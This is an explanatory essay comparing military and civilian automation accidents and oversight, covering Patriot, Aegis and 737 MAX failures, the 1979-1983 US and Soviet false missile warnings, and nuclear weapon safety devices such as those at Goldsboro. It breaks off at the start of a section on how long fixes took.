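# Automation accidents in military and civilian systems compared

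## What counts as an automation accident, and how oversight can catch one

An automation accident is serious harm that would not have happened without an automated function or people's reliance on it. The harm can be death, injury or a crippling financial loss. Armed forces, airlines and stock markets have all had such accidents, because all of them automate dangerous decisions that leave people little time to think. US Patriot batteries, which shoot down incoming missiles and aircraft, destroyed two friendly aircraft in 2003, killing three airmen. The trading firm Knight Capital sent unintended orders into the US stock market for 45 minutes in 2012. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after Boeing added flight-control software that it had not explained well to pilots.

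In civil aviation, a government regulator certifies a manufacturer's aircraft, meaning it decides whether the aircraft is safe enough to enter service. An armed service mostly certifies its own weapons, and it also investigates its own accidents. Which arrangement catches more errors is an open question, and answering it requires defining what an accident is and what it means to catch one.

### Accidents and near misses

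The word "necessary" in the definition means that the harm would not have happened without the automated function, or without people's trust in it. An accident can meet this condition even if nothing breaks. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft that crashed although every part of it had worked. Its legs gave off spurious signals as they unfolded during the descent, which was normal for them. The software treated the signals as a touchdown, as its specification required, and shut off the engines too early.

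The sociologist Charles Perrow defined an accident more narrowly, as a failure that damages more than one unit of a system and disrupts its output. He called a failure an incident if its damage stays within a part or a single unit. Leveson and colleagues object that both definitions assume a failure, which the Mars lander did not have. The choice of definition also affects who gets blamed. In 2017, the destroyer USS John McCain hit an oil tanker near the Strait of Malacca and ten sailors died. The US Navy at first blamed the crew, but later investigations found problems with the ship's navigation software. According to *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of military software accidents, blaming the crew in such cases rests on the idea that software fails only when the code misses its performance requirements.

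Even under a wide definition, the US cruiser Vincennes is a borderline case. The ship shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing nearly 300 people. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, report that the ship's Aegis combat system worked correctly and tracked the aircraft as climbing, while the crew reported a descent. The case arguably counts as an automation accident, but only because the crew got their information about the airspace through the system.

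A near miss is a failure that could have caused serious harm but did not. In 1979, for example, US missile-warning computers falsely reported a major Soviet nuclear attack.

### How a person supervises a machine

In most of these systems, the machine acts or recommends an action, and a person monitors it and can intervene. Engineers call this supervisory control. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, distinguishes three versions of control, which differ in what happens if the person does nothing. With a human "in the loop", the machine stops after each task and doesn't continue until the person approves. With a human "on the loop", the machine continues until someone stops it. With a human "out of the loop", nobody can monitor the machine or intervene in time, as with a thermostat in an empty house.

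These labels describe the mode a system is set to as much as the system itself. Patriot and Aegis, for example, each have one mode in which the computer picks out threats and the crew fires, and another in which the computer fires unless the crew stops it.

According to Scharre, the damage a failing system can do depends on how hazardous its task is and how long it runs between failing and being corrected. If a machine repeats a wrong action once a second and its supervisor needs two minutes to notice, understand and stop it, the machine will take 120 wrong actions. With a slow machine, the same supervisor might prevent all but one. In Scharre's analysis, control therefore requires an operator who can predict how the machine will behave, including where it will fail, and correct it when the prediction is wrong.

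John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who helped the US Army study its 2003 Patriot accidents, concluded that people are very poor at the monitoring that supervisory control requires, according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking or to miss problems it does not flag. A human who is in the loop only on paper may therefore add very little oversight. Kahn and colleagues quote a researcher who said that a semi-automatic system with a badly trained crew is in practice a fully automatic one.

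### Three checkpoints

Oversight can catch an error before the system enters service, while it is in operation, or after its first failure.

Before a system enters service, the people who can catch an error are its designers, testers and certifiers. In a simple example from Leveson and colleagues, an engineer foresees that a technician might cross two wires and gives the connectors shapes that only fit the right way. Errors found in testing can still reach service. Hawley tested an early version of the Patriot's controls with users and found them so error-prone that, in his telling, an insect landing on them could change the settings. The Army had already spent the money and fielded them anyway, so the failure lay with whoever could have held the system back. *Machine Failing* attributes such outcomes to a rigid sequence of specification, design, building and testing, in which operators are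 consulted only at the end, when changing the design costs too much. It cites a study of military aviation mishaps (the US armed forces' word for accidents) that places 70 to 90 percent of safety-relevant decisions in the concept stage, before there is anything to test.

During operation, someone at or near the controls has to catch the accident. On a US aircraft carrier, even the lowest-ranked sailor on deck has a duty to suspend flight operations when they see a danger. They don't need to ask a superior, and they aren't penalized for being wrong. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts observed this rule in practice during long stays aboard for *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987). In one of the 2003 Patriot accidents, the operator missed the system's error. The system classified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile and recommended firing; the operator approved without checking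 the other information available, and the pilot died.

After a first failure, catching an automation accident means finding the fault and removing it everywhere before it does harm again. The Navy's written flying rules work this way. Rochlin and colleagues call them a "book of historical errors", in which past bad outcomes have become prohibitions. Oversight did not prevent a second accident with the 737 MAX. The same software was involved in the crashes of Lion Air Flight 610 on 29 October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 on 10 March 2019.

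### Five questions for every case

Accident reports differ in what they dwell on, so a comparison has to put the same questions to each case:

1. What did the automation do: act, recommend, or only display information?
2. Who had approved it for use?
3. Could anyone have stopped it?
4. How soon did someone fix the fault everywhere?
5. What did the investigators publish?

The question about approval belongs to the checkpoint before a system enters service, and the question about stopping belongs to the checkpoint during operation. Speed of repair and publication concern what happens after the first failure. Publication affects repair because an operator on another continent can hardly fix a fault that nobody has disclosed.

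It is hard to judge whether anyone could have stopped the machine, because many automated systems have no safe state to stop in. Leveson and colleagues point out that the junior sailor on the carrier can only call off the landing, which is nearly always safe because the sea around a carrier holds little other traffic. A trading firm can disconnect its computers, but doing so costs money. A pilot cannot halt an aircraft in mid-air to think, and a missile crew that holds its fire may be the next target.

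### Two theories of why accidents happen

Two schools of thought disagree about how much any of this oversight can achieve. Perrow founded the more pessimistic one after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant. In *Normal Accidents* (1999, first published in 1984), he argues that two properties, interactive complexity and tight coupling, together make a major accident almost inevitable. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) defines interactive complexity as the potential for parts of a system to affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot see or quickly understand. It defines tight coupling as parts depending on one another so closely that a change in one rapidly alters the rest. Where both are present, small faults combine unpredictably and spread before anyone can work out what is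 happening. "Normal" here means that the accident follows from the structure of the system, not that it is frequent.

Perrow also saw problems with the obvious remedies. Tight coupling requires central command because trouble spreads fast, while complexity requires local discretion because only the people nearby understand the trouble. An organisation cannot fully have both. Backup devices also add complexity. In 1966, a piece of zirconium installed as an extra safety feature in the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted.

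The rival school began in the mid-1980s at the University of California, Berkeley, where Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin studied organisations that seemed to be exceptions to Perrow's prediction. They chose an electricity grid, air traffic control and the flight decks of two aircraft carriers, so their theory of high-reliability organisations drew on both civilian and military systems from the start. The carriers impressed them most. Almost the whole crew of a carrier changes every forty months or so, and many sailors arrive with no experience of aircraft. Yet by April 1987 the USS Enterprise had made 250,000 arrested landings, each needing four separate settings of the arresting machinery. In about a million settings, there was no recorded case of a reportable error that lost an aircraft. Rochlin and colleagues credited constant retraining and cross-checking, with as many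 as a dozen people listening for anything out of place. The political scientist Scott Sagan, quoted in *High reliability organizations* (2019), summarised the school's belief that well-designed organisations "can compensate for well-known human frailties".

Neither theory fits the evidence well. Perrow classed nuclear weapons, aircraft and military early warning as complex, tightly coupled systems, and put manufacturing among the safer ones. But airlines have very few accidents for the amount they fly, as Leveson and colleagues note, no nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident, and oil refineries have a poor record. Perrow admitted in a footnote that his argument might be circular, since he may have judged some systems loosely coupled because they had few accidents. The Berkeley examples, for their part, do not show that good habits can make a tightly coupled system safe. Air traffic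 control is safe largely because its designers loosened the coupling, with separate sectors and wide spacing between aircraft, and a carrier in peacetime can postpone its flying in bad weather. Leveson and colleagues sensibly conclude that complexity and coupling are largely choices that engineers make, and so can be corrected before a system enters service.

Still, the two schools are useful because they predict different accident records. If Perrow is right, military and civilian systems with similar structures should fail in similar ways whoever oversees them, and their accidents should look like unlikely combinations of small faults. If the Berkeley group is right, organisations with similar equipment should have quite different records, and the good ones should not repeat their mistakes. Accidents caused by faults that someone already knew about don't fit either theory well. *Machine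 Failing* gives an example from the Gulf War, when a Patriot battery failed to intercept a Scud missile that killed 28 US soldiers in their barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. Specialists understood the timing error responsible and had already written a patch, but they gave it low priority because they doubted that any crew would run the computer for so long without a restart. *Machine Failing* argues that both schools start their analysis too late, once the system is in the field.

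### Three possible answers

One view is that civilian oversight works better than military oversight because it is independent and open. A regulator with no stake in a programme can refuse to approve it, and a published investigation lets every other operator learn from one operator's disaster. If this is right, the civilian advantage should be largest after a first failure. However, regulators may be less independent than this view assumes, since they often delegate certification work to a manufacturer's own staff.

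Armed forces choose, drill and supervise their operators to a degree that no civilian employer can match, and the carrier studies are good evidence that this works. The opposite answer is therefore that discipline and testing make military oversight better, and the advantage should show in operation. But the Berkeley researchers watched crews in peacetime, and Rochlin and colleagues themselves wrote that war shifts the balance between safety and effectiveness.

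Organisations within a sector may also differ more than the sectors do. Kahn and colleagues compare the US Army's handling of Patriot with the US Navy's handling of Aegis, two systems with closely matching automatic functions. The Army made automatic engagement the default and trained its crews by rote, while the Navy put several qualified sailors on each decision and taught them to expect equipment faults. Both services still shot down aircraft they should have spared. Reliability can also vary within a single crew. APSF (2003), a US foundation for patient safety in anaesthesia, describes how the submarine Greeneville went from high to low reliability within hours, when crew members whose job was to question their commanding officer kept quiet.

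The cases that can test these answers are famous failures rather than a representative sample, so counting them does not give an accident rate. They also involve older technology. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report on autonomous weapons, describes Aegis and Patriot as systems of fixed rules whose behaviour engineers can in principle trace afterwards, which is part of why their accidents are so well understood. Successful oversight leaves much less evidence. When someone on a carrier corrects a wrong arresting-gear setting in time, the Navy does not treat it as a reportable incident, and nobody records it.

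## False missile warnings in the United States and the Soviet Union, 1979 to 1983

Missile warning is one of the few fields in which someone has counted the errors that people caught. In June 1980, US warning computers falsely reported Soviet missile attacks twice in one week, and the chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee asked two of its members, Hart and Goldwater, to investigate. Their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), found that officers had held several thousand conferences in eighteen months over things the sensors had picked up or might misread, none of which was an attack.

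The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983 were all near misses. In each one, the automation displayed a warning and passed it on but could not fire anything, and people had a few minutes to decide whether to believe the warning.

### From sensor to alert

The US system consisted of sensors, the computers and communication lines that processed and carried the sensor data, and command posts where officers assessed it. Satellites detected the heat of rocket engines, and ground radars then tracked the missiles in flight. Because satellites and radars relied on different signals, a natural event that triggered a false detection by a satellite was unlikely to trigger one by radar as well.

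Most of the data went to NORAD, the joint US-Canadian air defense command under Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. NORAD sent its analysis to the Pentagon's command center, to that center's backup in Maryland, and to the headquarters of Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles. The satellites and the radars that watched for submarine-launched missiles also sent data directly to all four posts. A missile from the Soviet Union would take about 30 minutes to arrive, and one from a submarine could take much less.

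Sunlit clouds shine in the infrared, as missiles do, so a warning satellite has to tell them apart. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) describes how the US satellites did this. Each satellite spun once every ten seconds and swept a line of about 6,000 detectors across the face of the Earth. Its electronics removed the slowly varying background and sent down any signal brighter than a set threshold. A comparison with the sweeps before and after then removed signals that had stayed in place, because clouds, unlike missiles, hardly move between sweeps.

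Each of these steps trades false alarms against missed or late detections. A higher threshold excludes more clouds but also faint rockets. The detectors picked up only wavelengths that water vapour and carbon dioxide absorb, which dims the sunlight reflected from low clouds. But the same absorption hides a missile until it has climbed 10 to 15 kilometres, which delays the warning by about a minute. Hart and Goldwater called the balance "a continuing problem". The designers favoured sensitivity, so officers regularly had false alarms to dismiss.

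### What one alarm was worth

U.S. officers dismissed false warnings through a system of conferences with three levels. Duty officers at the four posts held a missile display conference whenever the data looked odd or a change to the sensors might make it look odd. If NORAD's commander thought a threat was possible, a threat assessment conference brought in senior people such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The third level, a missile attack conference, would have brought in the president.

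| Conferences counted by Hart and Goldwater | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack | 0 | 0 |

Two of the four threat assessment conferences began with false data inside NORAD's computer system, and the other two began after sensors detected real objects. On 3 October 1979, a radar mistook an old rocket body falling out of orbit for a submarine-launched missile. The Pentagon telephoned Colonel William Odom, military assistant to the national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, at four in the morning. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), Odom said that the call made him wonder "how to use the remaining four or five minutes". The missiles detected on 15 March 1980 were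 part of a Soviet training exercise, and the possible paths of one included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon, as Odom (1980) reported in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*.

These counts allow a rough estimate of how likely any one alarm was to be real. Officers held 147 display conferences about possible threats in eighteen months, or 98 a year. If, for illustration, the chance of a real attack were 1 in 100 each year and the system never missed one, a century would bring on average one true alarm and 9,800 false ones, so about 1 in 10,000 alarms would be real. Threat assessment conferences were much rarer, at four in eighteen months or about 267 a century, but only about 1 in 270 would concern a real attack. Almost all alarms would be false even though the system detected every attack, because attacks are so much rarer than unusual clouds and faulty circuits.

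An alarm confirmed by a second, independent sensor is much more likely to be real. If a radar wrongly confirmed only one false alarm in 1,000, the 267 false alarms would shrink to about 0.27, and a confirmed alarm would be real about 79 percent of the time. The political situation also matters, because dismissing an alarm is easiest to justify in calm times. If officers believed that an attack had a 1 in 10 chance of coming within the month, then with about 0.22 false threat assessments a month, the next assessment would have a 31 percent chance of being real, before any radar check.

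Frequent false alarms also carry the opposite risk. After the June 1980 alarms, Defense Secretary Harold Brown wrote in a memo to President Carter that repeated false alarms must not "cause a real alarm to be ignored" (Department of Defense, *False Missile Alert*, 1980).

### 9 November 1979: a test shown as an attack

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a mass Soviet attack, including more than 200 missiles from submarines. A National Security Archive headline puts the total at 1,400. NORAD had been testing software with a simulated attack, and the simulation had somehow reached the live display. The system then sent the warning, as designed, to command centers in the United States, Canada and Britain.

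The direct lines from the sensors exposed the error. In *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979), Brown told Carter that officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed anomalies within a minute. The satellites were working normally and had detected no launches, and the radars had detected no missiles. Brown wrote that officers conclusively judged the attack false in under six minutes, while the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* says NORAD reached its verdict eight minutes after the first test data appeared.

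Ten fighters took off during the alarm. The aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war also took off, without him on board. Accounts differ on whether the nuclear forces reacted. Kimball (2019) writes that bombers and missiles went on full alert, but Brown told Carter in a memo that nobody had raised the alert level of any nuclear force. Brown was writing much closer to the event, although he had an interest in reassuring the president.

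Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents with commentary, calls this a distortion, because the simulation was running as a test and nobody could explain how it entered the live system. NORAD's investigators tried for four months to reproduce the failure. Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, reported to the Air Force that they had not succeeded, and left open whether a person, a computer or both had been at fault.

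NORAD officers had foreseen the danger and asked for a separate computer for testing, but the request failed for lack of funds. After the alarm, NORAD banned anyone from connecting the test computer to the main system without warning everyone concerned. It then built a $16 million test center outside the mountain, which began operating in September 1980. GAO, Congress's audit office, judged in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) that the failure had been preventable.

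### June 1980: a chip that wrote 2s

NORAD checked its lines to the other command posts by continuously sending them messages. These had the same format as a real attack report, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In late May 1980, a 46-cent chip in the equipment that assembled the messages began randomly replacing some of the zeros with 2s.

The first sign came on 28 May, when SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds. NORAD began looking for the cause, but nobody otherwise reacted. At 2:26 a.m. Washington time on 3 June, SAC's display showed two missiles from submarines and then, seconds later, 200. SAC's officers telephoned NORAD, whose own screens got their data by another route and showed nothing. SAC still ordered its bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines, a precaution it took even on ambiguous data. Twelve minutes after the two missiles appeared,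 the Pentagon's screens also began to show missiles, and soon they listed 220 long-range missiles that had supposedly already landed.

Hart and Goldwater give three reasons why the officers disbelieved all this within minutes: the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and they differed from post to post. The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference largely to make sure everyone knew there was no attack. But the procedure for such a conference included readying the Pacific Command's airborne command post, and that aircraft took off after NORAD had already confirmed there was no threat, a small example of what Perrow calls tight coupling.

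NORAD added a software check to catch any repeat of the error, then ran its computers in the same arrangement as on 3 June to find the source. On the afternoon of 6 June the error recurred, and the new check did not catch it. SAC's display showed 2,000 missiles, and the bomber crews started their engines again. Officers contained this alarm without a threat assessment conference, according to the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980). NORAD then switched to a backup computer with different hardware and software.

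Investigators blamed the chip, although NORAD could not make it fail again in tests. A cheap part is a poor explanation anyway, since chips fail all the time. GAO pointed to insufficient software checks on outgoing messages, and NORAD's officers had no screen that showed them what they were sending. The lasting changes dealt with this weakness:

- Line checks no longer looked like attack reports.
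- New software compared each outgoing message with the data that had gone into it.
- NORAD's command post gained a display of everything it transmitted.
- SAC would no longer alert its crews until NORAD vouched for the warning or the sensors confirmed it directly, according to Budura (1980), in *3/6 June False Indications*, a NORAD talking paper.

Brown told Carter that officials should be "brutally honest internally" but make their repairs "with a minimum of publicity". Congress still published Hart and Goldwater's unclassified report in October 1980, four months after the alarms, and GAO's report followed in May 1981.

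These reports differ more on the danger than on the causes. Hart and Goldwater wrote that "in no way" had the United States been close to starting a nuclear war. They argued that starting a bomber's engines protects it from being destroyed on the ground, and that many further steps, all under senior control, must follow before an attack. Yet GAO told Congress in 1985 that US forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose work the National Security Archive summarises, objected that the same faults could have had worse results during a political crisis or alongside a real Soviet missile test. His objection fits the arithmetic above. The officers were right to be sceptical, but partly because nobody expected war in June 1980.

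Memories of these events are unreliable. Robert Gates, later defense secretary, retold a story in a memoir in which Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report some 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say that there were 2,200. In the story, Brzezinski was a minute from calling the president when he learned that the alarm was false. The National Security Archive's 2012 collection dates the call to 9 November 1979, which Gates's mention of an exercise tape also suggests. Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980. The June date fits better, since that alarm began at 2:26 a.m. and Odom wrote that he had monitored the conference call that night. Accounts of the Soviet alarm of 1983 depend much more on recollection, because there is little other evidence.

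### 26 September 1983: sunlight on cloud

The Soviet Union's early-warning satellites, called Oko ("eye"), formally entered service in December 1982. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, counts seven in operation in September 1983, while Podvig's 2000 article with Forden and Postol gives nine. Their elongated orbits ranged from about 1,200 to about 32,000 kilometres above the Earth. Once a day, each satellite reached its highest point over northern Europe, from which it could see the US missile fields at the edge of the Earth's disc.

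The designers chose this grazing view to prevent false alarms. A rising missile would stand out against black space, and sunlight reflected from the ground or low cloud would cross a long stretch of absorbing air before it reached the satellite.

Shortly after midnight in Moscow on 26 September 1983, the satellite Cosmos 1382 was nearing the top of its orbit. Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, a major missile field, lay on a straight line between the satellite and the sun. Forden and colleagues think high clouds lay over Malmstrom, above most of the air that would normally have dimmed the light from them. Clouds usually scatter sunlight in all directions, but close to the equinox the angles let them act like mirrors. The satellite's detectors therefore received far more light than the designers had allowed for.

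The computer reported one launch. Within minutes it reported four more, probably as the light caught other clouds, and the warning changed to "missile attack". The alarm reached the command center at Serpukhov-15, south of Moscow, where Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge. His crew checked the equipment and software and found no malfunction. Operators could also look at the picture from the satellite's sensors, and it did not confirm a launch. Petrov reported to his superiors that the alarm was false.

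In later interviews, Petrov gave several reasons. He said that nobody starts a war with only five missiles, and that the system was new and had produced false alarms before. Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2019) says that he had ten minutes to decide, and that he also mentioned that the ground radars had detected nothing. The radar evidence was weaker than it sounds. According to Forden and colleagues, satellites could give about 30 minutes of warning and radars at most 15, so the radars would have shown nothing for the first quarter of an hour even in a real attack.

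### What is documented, and what Petrov remembered

Podvig describes documents on Soviet nuclear incidents as "virtually nonexistent", so historians rely on memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories. Parts of the 1983 story have a source besides Petrov. Yuri Votintsev, who had commanded the Soviet missile-defence forces, disclosed the alarm in the early 1990s. Podvig cites his memoirs for the high-level commission that investigated the alarm and reportedly found that the software had mishandled the signal in difficult lighting. The cloud explanation is consistent with that finding, but it is a reconstruction from orbits and the position of the sun, and Forden and colleagues call it a guess.

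Petrov's own word is the only evidence for his state of mind and his reasons. He told interviewers that he had thought the odds were 50/50, that he had "a funny feeling in my gut", and that any of his fellow officers would have reported a real attack. Accounts conflict on some details. *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound* (Sweeney, 2022) quotes Petrov telling the BBC that all he had to do was reach for the phone, which implies that no warning would have reached his superiors without him. Podvig concludes that the first alarm had already gone to the General Staff automatically before Petrov gave his assessment. Chatham House, a British policy institute, says that bad weather prevented a visual check, whereas Podvig says that the crew made one and saw no missile.

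Petrov's superiors praised him at first. Investigators then questioned him at length, and he received a reprimand for errors in his logbook. He believed they wanted a scapegoat for a system that had gone into service with known flaws. In 2004 he said that if he had been decorated, the system's eminent designers would have had to "take the rap".

The Soviet Union fixed the fault within about a year. In 1984 it apparently began to keep a warning satellite in a fixed position over the eastern Atlantic. This satellite viewed the missile fields from a different direction, so reflected sunlight could not interfere with both views at once. Engineers also changed the software to filter out such reflections. The alarm and the repairs were kept secret, and the public learned of the alarm only in the 1990s.

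### How close the 1983 alarm came to war

In the standard account, Petrov prevented a nuclear war. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* (2016) says the alarm "nearly led to nuclear war". The timing supports this view, because Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier, killing all 269 people on board, and Soviet leaders had feared an American first strike for years. In 2000, Podvig and his co-authors called the incident "all but disastrous".

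By 2025, Podvig thought the danger "somewhat exaggerated", because there were several safeguards above Petrov. Alarms reached the General Staff fairly regularly, and its officers knew how unreliable the system was. If they had believed this one, the leadership would at most have issued a "preliminary command", which opened the channels for sending a launch order but was not itself an order to launch. The leaders would then have waited for confirmation, normally nuclear explosions on Soviet soil.

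Soviet command centers also caught earlier errors. In January 1978, a radar commander showing his station to a visiting party official ran a training program without telling headquarters, and the General Staff received a warning of a missile attack from China. An army command center cancelled the warning about seven minutes before the supposed impact, and nobody started the launch procedure. In the mid-1970s, about thirty missile command centers received an order to go on combat alert because of a malfunction. All but one recognised the order as a mistake and ignored it.

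Podvig argues persuasively about what Soviet procedure required. His argument about what frightened leaders would have done is weaker, because it relies on the lack of evidence that anyone prepared to act, and the archives that might hold such evidence are closed. The safeguards he describes also depended on officers distrusting their equipment and on a policy of waiting for explosions before firing back, both of which can change. A more reliable system would erode that distrust. Since 2020, Russia's published doctrine has allowed nuclear use on "reliable data" that missiles are on their way, although Podvig doubts that this has become the preferred option.

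## What nuclear weapons organisations learned from accidents

A false missile warning is dangerous only if people act on it, so they have a chance to catch the error, but nobody can intervene once a nuclear bomb falls out of a broken aircraft. Whether the bomb explodes depends on devices that engineers fitted years earlier, and the accident may be the first realistic test of them.

### Always and never

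A nuclear weapon should always explode when its owners order it to and never explode otherwise. Wellerstein's *The final switch* (2013) takes this formulation from the journalist Eric Schlosser, author of *Command and Control* (2013), a history of US nuclear weapons accidents. The two demands conflict because each lock against an accidental explosion might jam when the order comes. Locks also add weight and take time to undo.

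Crews carrying early US nuclear bombs kept a capsule of nuclear material outside the bomb and inserted it on the way to the target, so an earlier crash could set off only the ordinary explosive. *The History of Nuclear Weapon Safety Devices* (Plummer and Greenwood, 1998) says the armed forces gave this up because last-minute assembly would take too long if the Soviet Union attacked by surprise. From the late 1950s they deployed "sealed-pit" weapons, which held the nuclear material permanently inside a shell of high explosive and depended on switches for safety.

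Officials trusted the weapons' switches to prevent accidental detonation. In 1958, the Joint Chiefs of Staff counted four separate control mechanisms and called the risk a "negligible factor". An officer told President Eisenhower that the probability "approaches zero". The National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014) includes both statements and a franker 1959 study by Sandia, the laboratory responsible for the weapons' electrical and safety systems. The physicist Carl Carlson, apparently the study's author, wrote that keeping weapons ready for use made safety "fundamentally a matter of playing percentages".

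### Goldsboro, 1961

Shortly after midnight on 24 January 1961, a B-52 bomber with a leaking wing broke up near Goldsboro, North Carolina, killing three of its eight crew. It was on airborne alert, the practice of keeping armed bombers in the air around the clock, and carried two Mark 39 hydrogen bombs. *Brush with Catastrophe* (Hancock, 2021) puts the yield of each at 3.8 megatons, about 250 times that of the Hiroshima bomb.

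A Mark 39 bomb armed itself in stages as it fell. The crew normally started the process by pulling out safing pins with a lanyard that ran to the cockpit. In this case the aircraft's frame twisted as it broke up, and the lanyards pulled the pins out of both bombs. One bomb then went through the rest of the sequence. A generator supplied power as the bomb left the bay, pressure switches closed, the parachute opened, a timer ran down and the batteries fired. When the bomb hit the ground, a crush switch sent the signal to explode. The bomb didn't explode because one more switch, which needed a 28-volt signal from the cockpit, was still set to "safe".

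The other bomb's parachute did not open, and the bomb buried itself in a field before its timer had finished. Bickelman (1961), in *Accident Report of B52G Aircraft Crash Near Seymour Johnson Air Force Base*, recorded what Sandia and its partners found in the wreckage:

| Component | Bomb with open parachute | Bomb in free fall |
|---|---|---|
| Safing pins | Pulled out | Pulled out |
| Low-voltage battery | Fired | Fired |
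| Timer | Ran to the end | Stopped on impact after 12 to 15 seconds |
| High-voltage battery | Fired | Did not fire |
| Arm/safe switch | Safe | Dial showed "arm", but the impact had wrecked the switch |

Bickelman concluded that the safety features of both bombs had behaved normally, but Parker Jones, who supervised nuclear weapons safety at Sandia, was much more critical when he reviewed the accident in 1969. According to The Commercial Dispatch's *U.S. came close to nuclear disaster in 1961* (2013), Jones found that one of the bomb's four safety mechanisms was ineffective in the air and that the aircraft's break-up had defeated two others, leaving "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch". Jones wrote that the bomb "did not possess adequate safety for the airborne-alert role".

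Some specialists think Jones's verdict has led to exaggeration. Maggelet (2013), in *Goldsboro 19 Steps Away from Detonation*, objects that two crew members had to apply a specific voltage and current for a specific time before the last switch would turn. The switch was designed that way, and it did hold. But in an internal Sandia film, transcribed by Wellerstein, engineers say that such switches had operated inadvertently in "30-some incidents". Plummer and Greenwood add that in a fire, 28 volts can relatively easily reach the terminals of a safety device.

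The Joint Chiefs were wrong to count mechanisms without asking whether one event could defeat several. Suppose each of four mechanisms has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in a crash. If the failures are independent, the chance that all four fail is 1 in a trillion. If the crash itself defeats three of them, the chance rises to 1 in 1,000. Sandia already had a modification under way to remove the lanyards, and after Goldsboro its analysts urged the Air Force to hurry.

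Structural failure, not automation, caused the crash, but the bomb came close to causing an automation accident. Its automatic sequence responded to the aircraft breaking up as it would have to a bombing run, much as the Mars Polar Lander's software treated the jolt of the legs deploying as a landing.

### Palomares, Thule and Damascus

On 17 January 1966, a B-52 collided with its refuelling tanker over Palomares, Spain. The high explosive in two of the bomber's four bombs went off on the ground and scattered radioactive material. A third bomb fell into the sea, and the Navy did not recover it until April. Palomares made contamination a practical and diplomatic problem, but the airborne alert flights continued. Two years later, another B-52 crashed near Thule in Greenland, and fire destroyed all four of its bombs. The Pentagon then ended airborne alert, seven years after Goldsboro (Arms Control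 Wonk, 2013).

Less than two months after the Thule accident, the defence official Carl Walske set numerical limits on the risk of premature detonation: 1 in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, and 1 in a million per accident. The House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), written by a panel of three physicists led by Sidney Drell, used these limits as its standard.

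The accident at Damascus, Arkansas, in September 1980 mostly affected what the public knew. A repairman in a missile silo dropped a wrench socket, which punctured a fuel tank. About eight hours later the missile exploded and threw its warhead, intact, out of the silo. Unredacted's *Document Friday* (2013) credits the explosion with prompting the Department of Defense's *Narrative Summaries of Accidents Involving U.S. Nuclear Weapons*, a public list of 32 accidents since 1950. The gain in openness was modest because the Air Force had already released 26 of the summaries in 1977.

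None of these three was an automation accident. Aircraft collided or crashed, and someone dropped a tool.

### Strong links and weak links

Before 1968, engineers calculated safety from assumptions about how a damaged weapon would behave. They assumed, for example, that solder would melt in a fire and break the circuit. Plummer and Greenwood call this a fatal flaw, because some of the assumptions had no technical basis. In 1968 Sandia began studying how to design for accidents deliberately, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Final Development Report for the B61-7 Bomb*. By 1972 it had a design that should fail in a predictable way even if nobody can predict the accident:

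- A barrier surrounds the parts needed for a nuclear explosion and keeps out stray energy.
- Two rugged mechanical switches, called strong links, provide the only ways through the barrier. One opens on a coded signal from the operator, and the other on motion that matches a real flight to the target.
- A weak link, often a capacitor that melts easily, is essential for firing. In a fire it fails before the strong links or the barrier do, and the weapon is then dead.

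A strong link's code often has 24 steps, and in most strong links a wrong step locks the device. Two possibilities at each step give about 16.8 million patterns, and designers choose ones that faulty wiring is unlikely to produce. The Drell panel put the chance that a strong link fails to isolate the warhead in an accident at less than 1 in 1,000, so two independent strong links meet Walske's limit of 1 in a million. In a crash like Goldsboro, the fall might open the motion switch, but neither the fall nor a stray 28-volt current would supply the code.

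Engineers also developed an insensitive high explosive, mainly to prevent another accident like the one at Palomares. Conventional explosive can detonate if it hits something at about 100 miles per hour, while the insensitive kind needs an impact at 1,200 or more. But the insensitive kind has only two-thirds as much energy per pound, so it makes warheads heavier. In 1983, officials chose conventional explosive for the main warhead of the Trident II submarine missile. The safer kind would have required a smaller yield, perhaps 10 percent less range, or seven warheads per missile instead of eight.

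### From known hazard to fix

The Drell panel complained that serious problems had gone unattended for at least a decade after officials knew of them. The dates bear this out:

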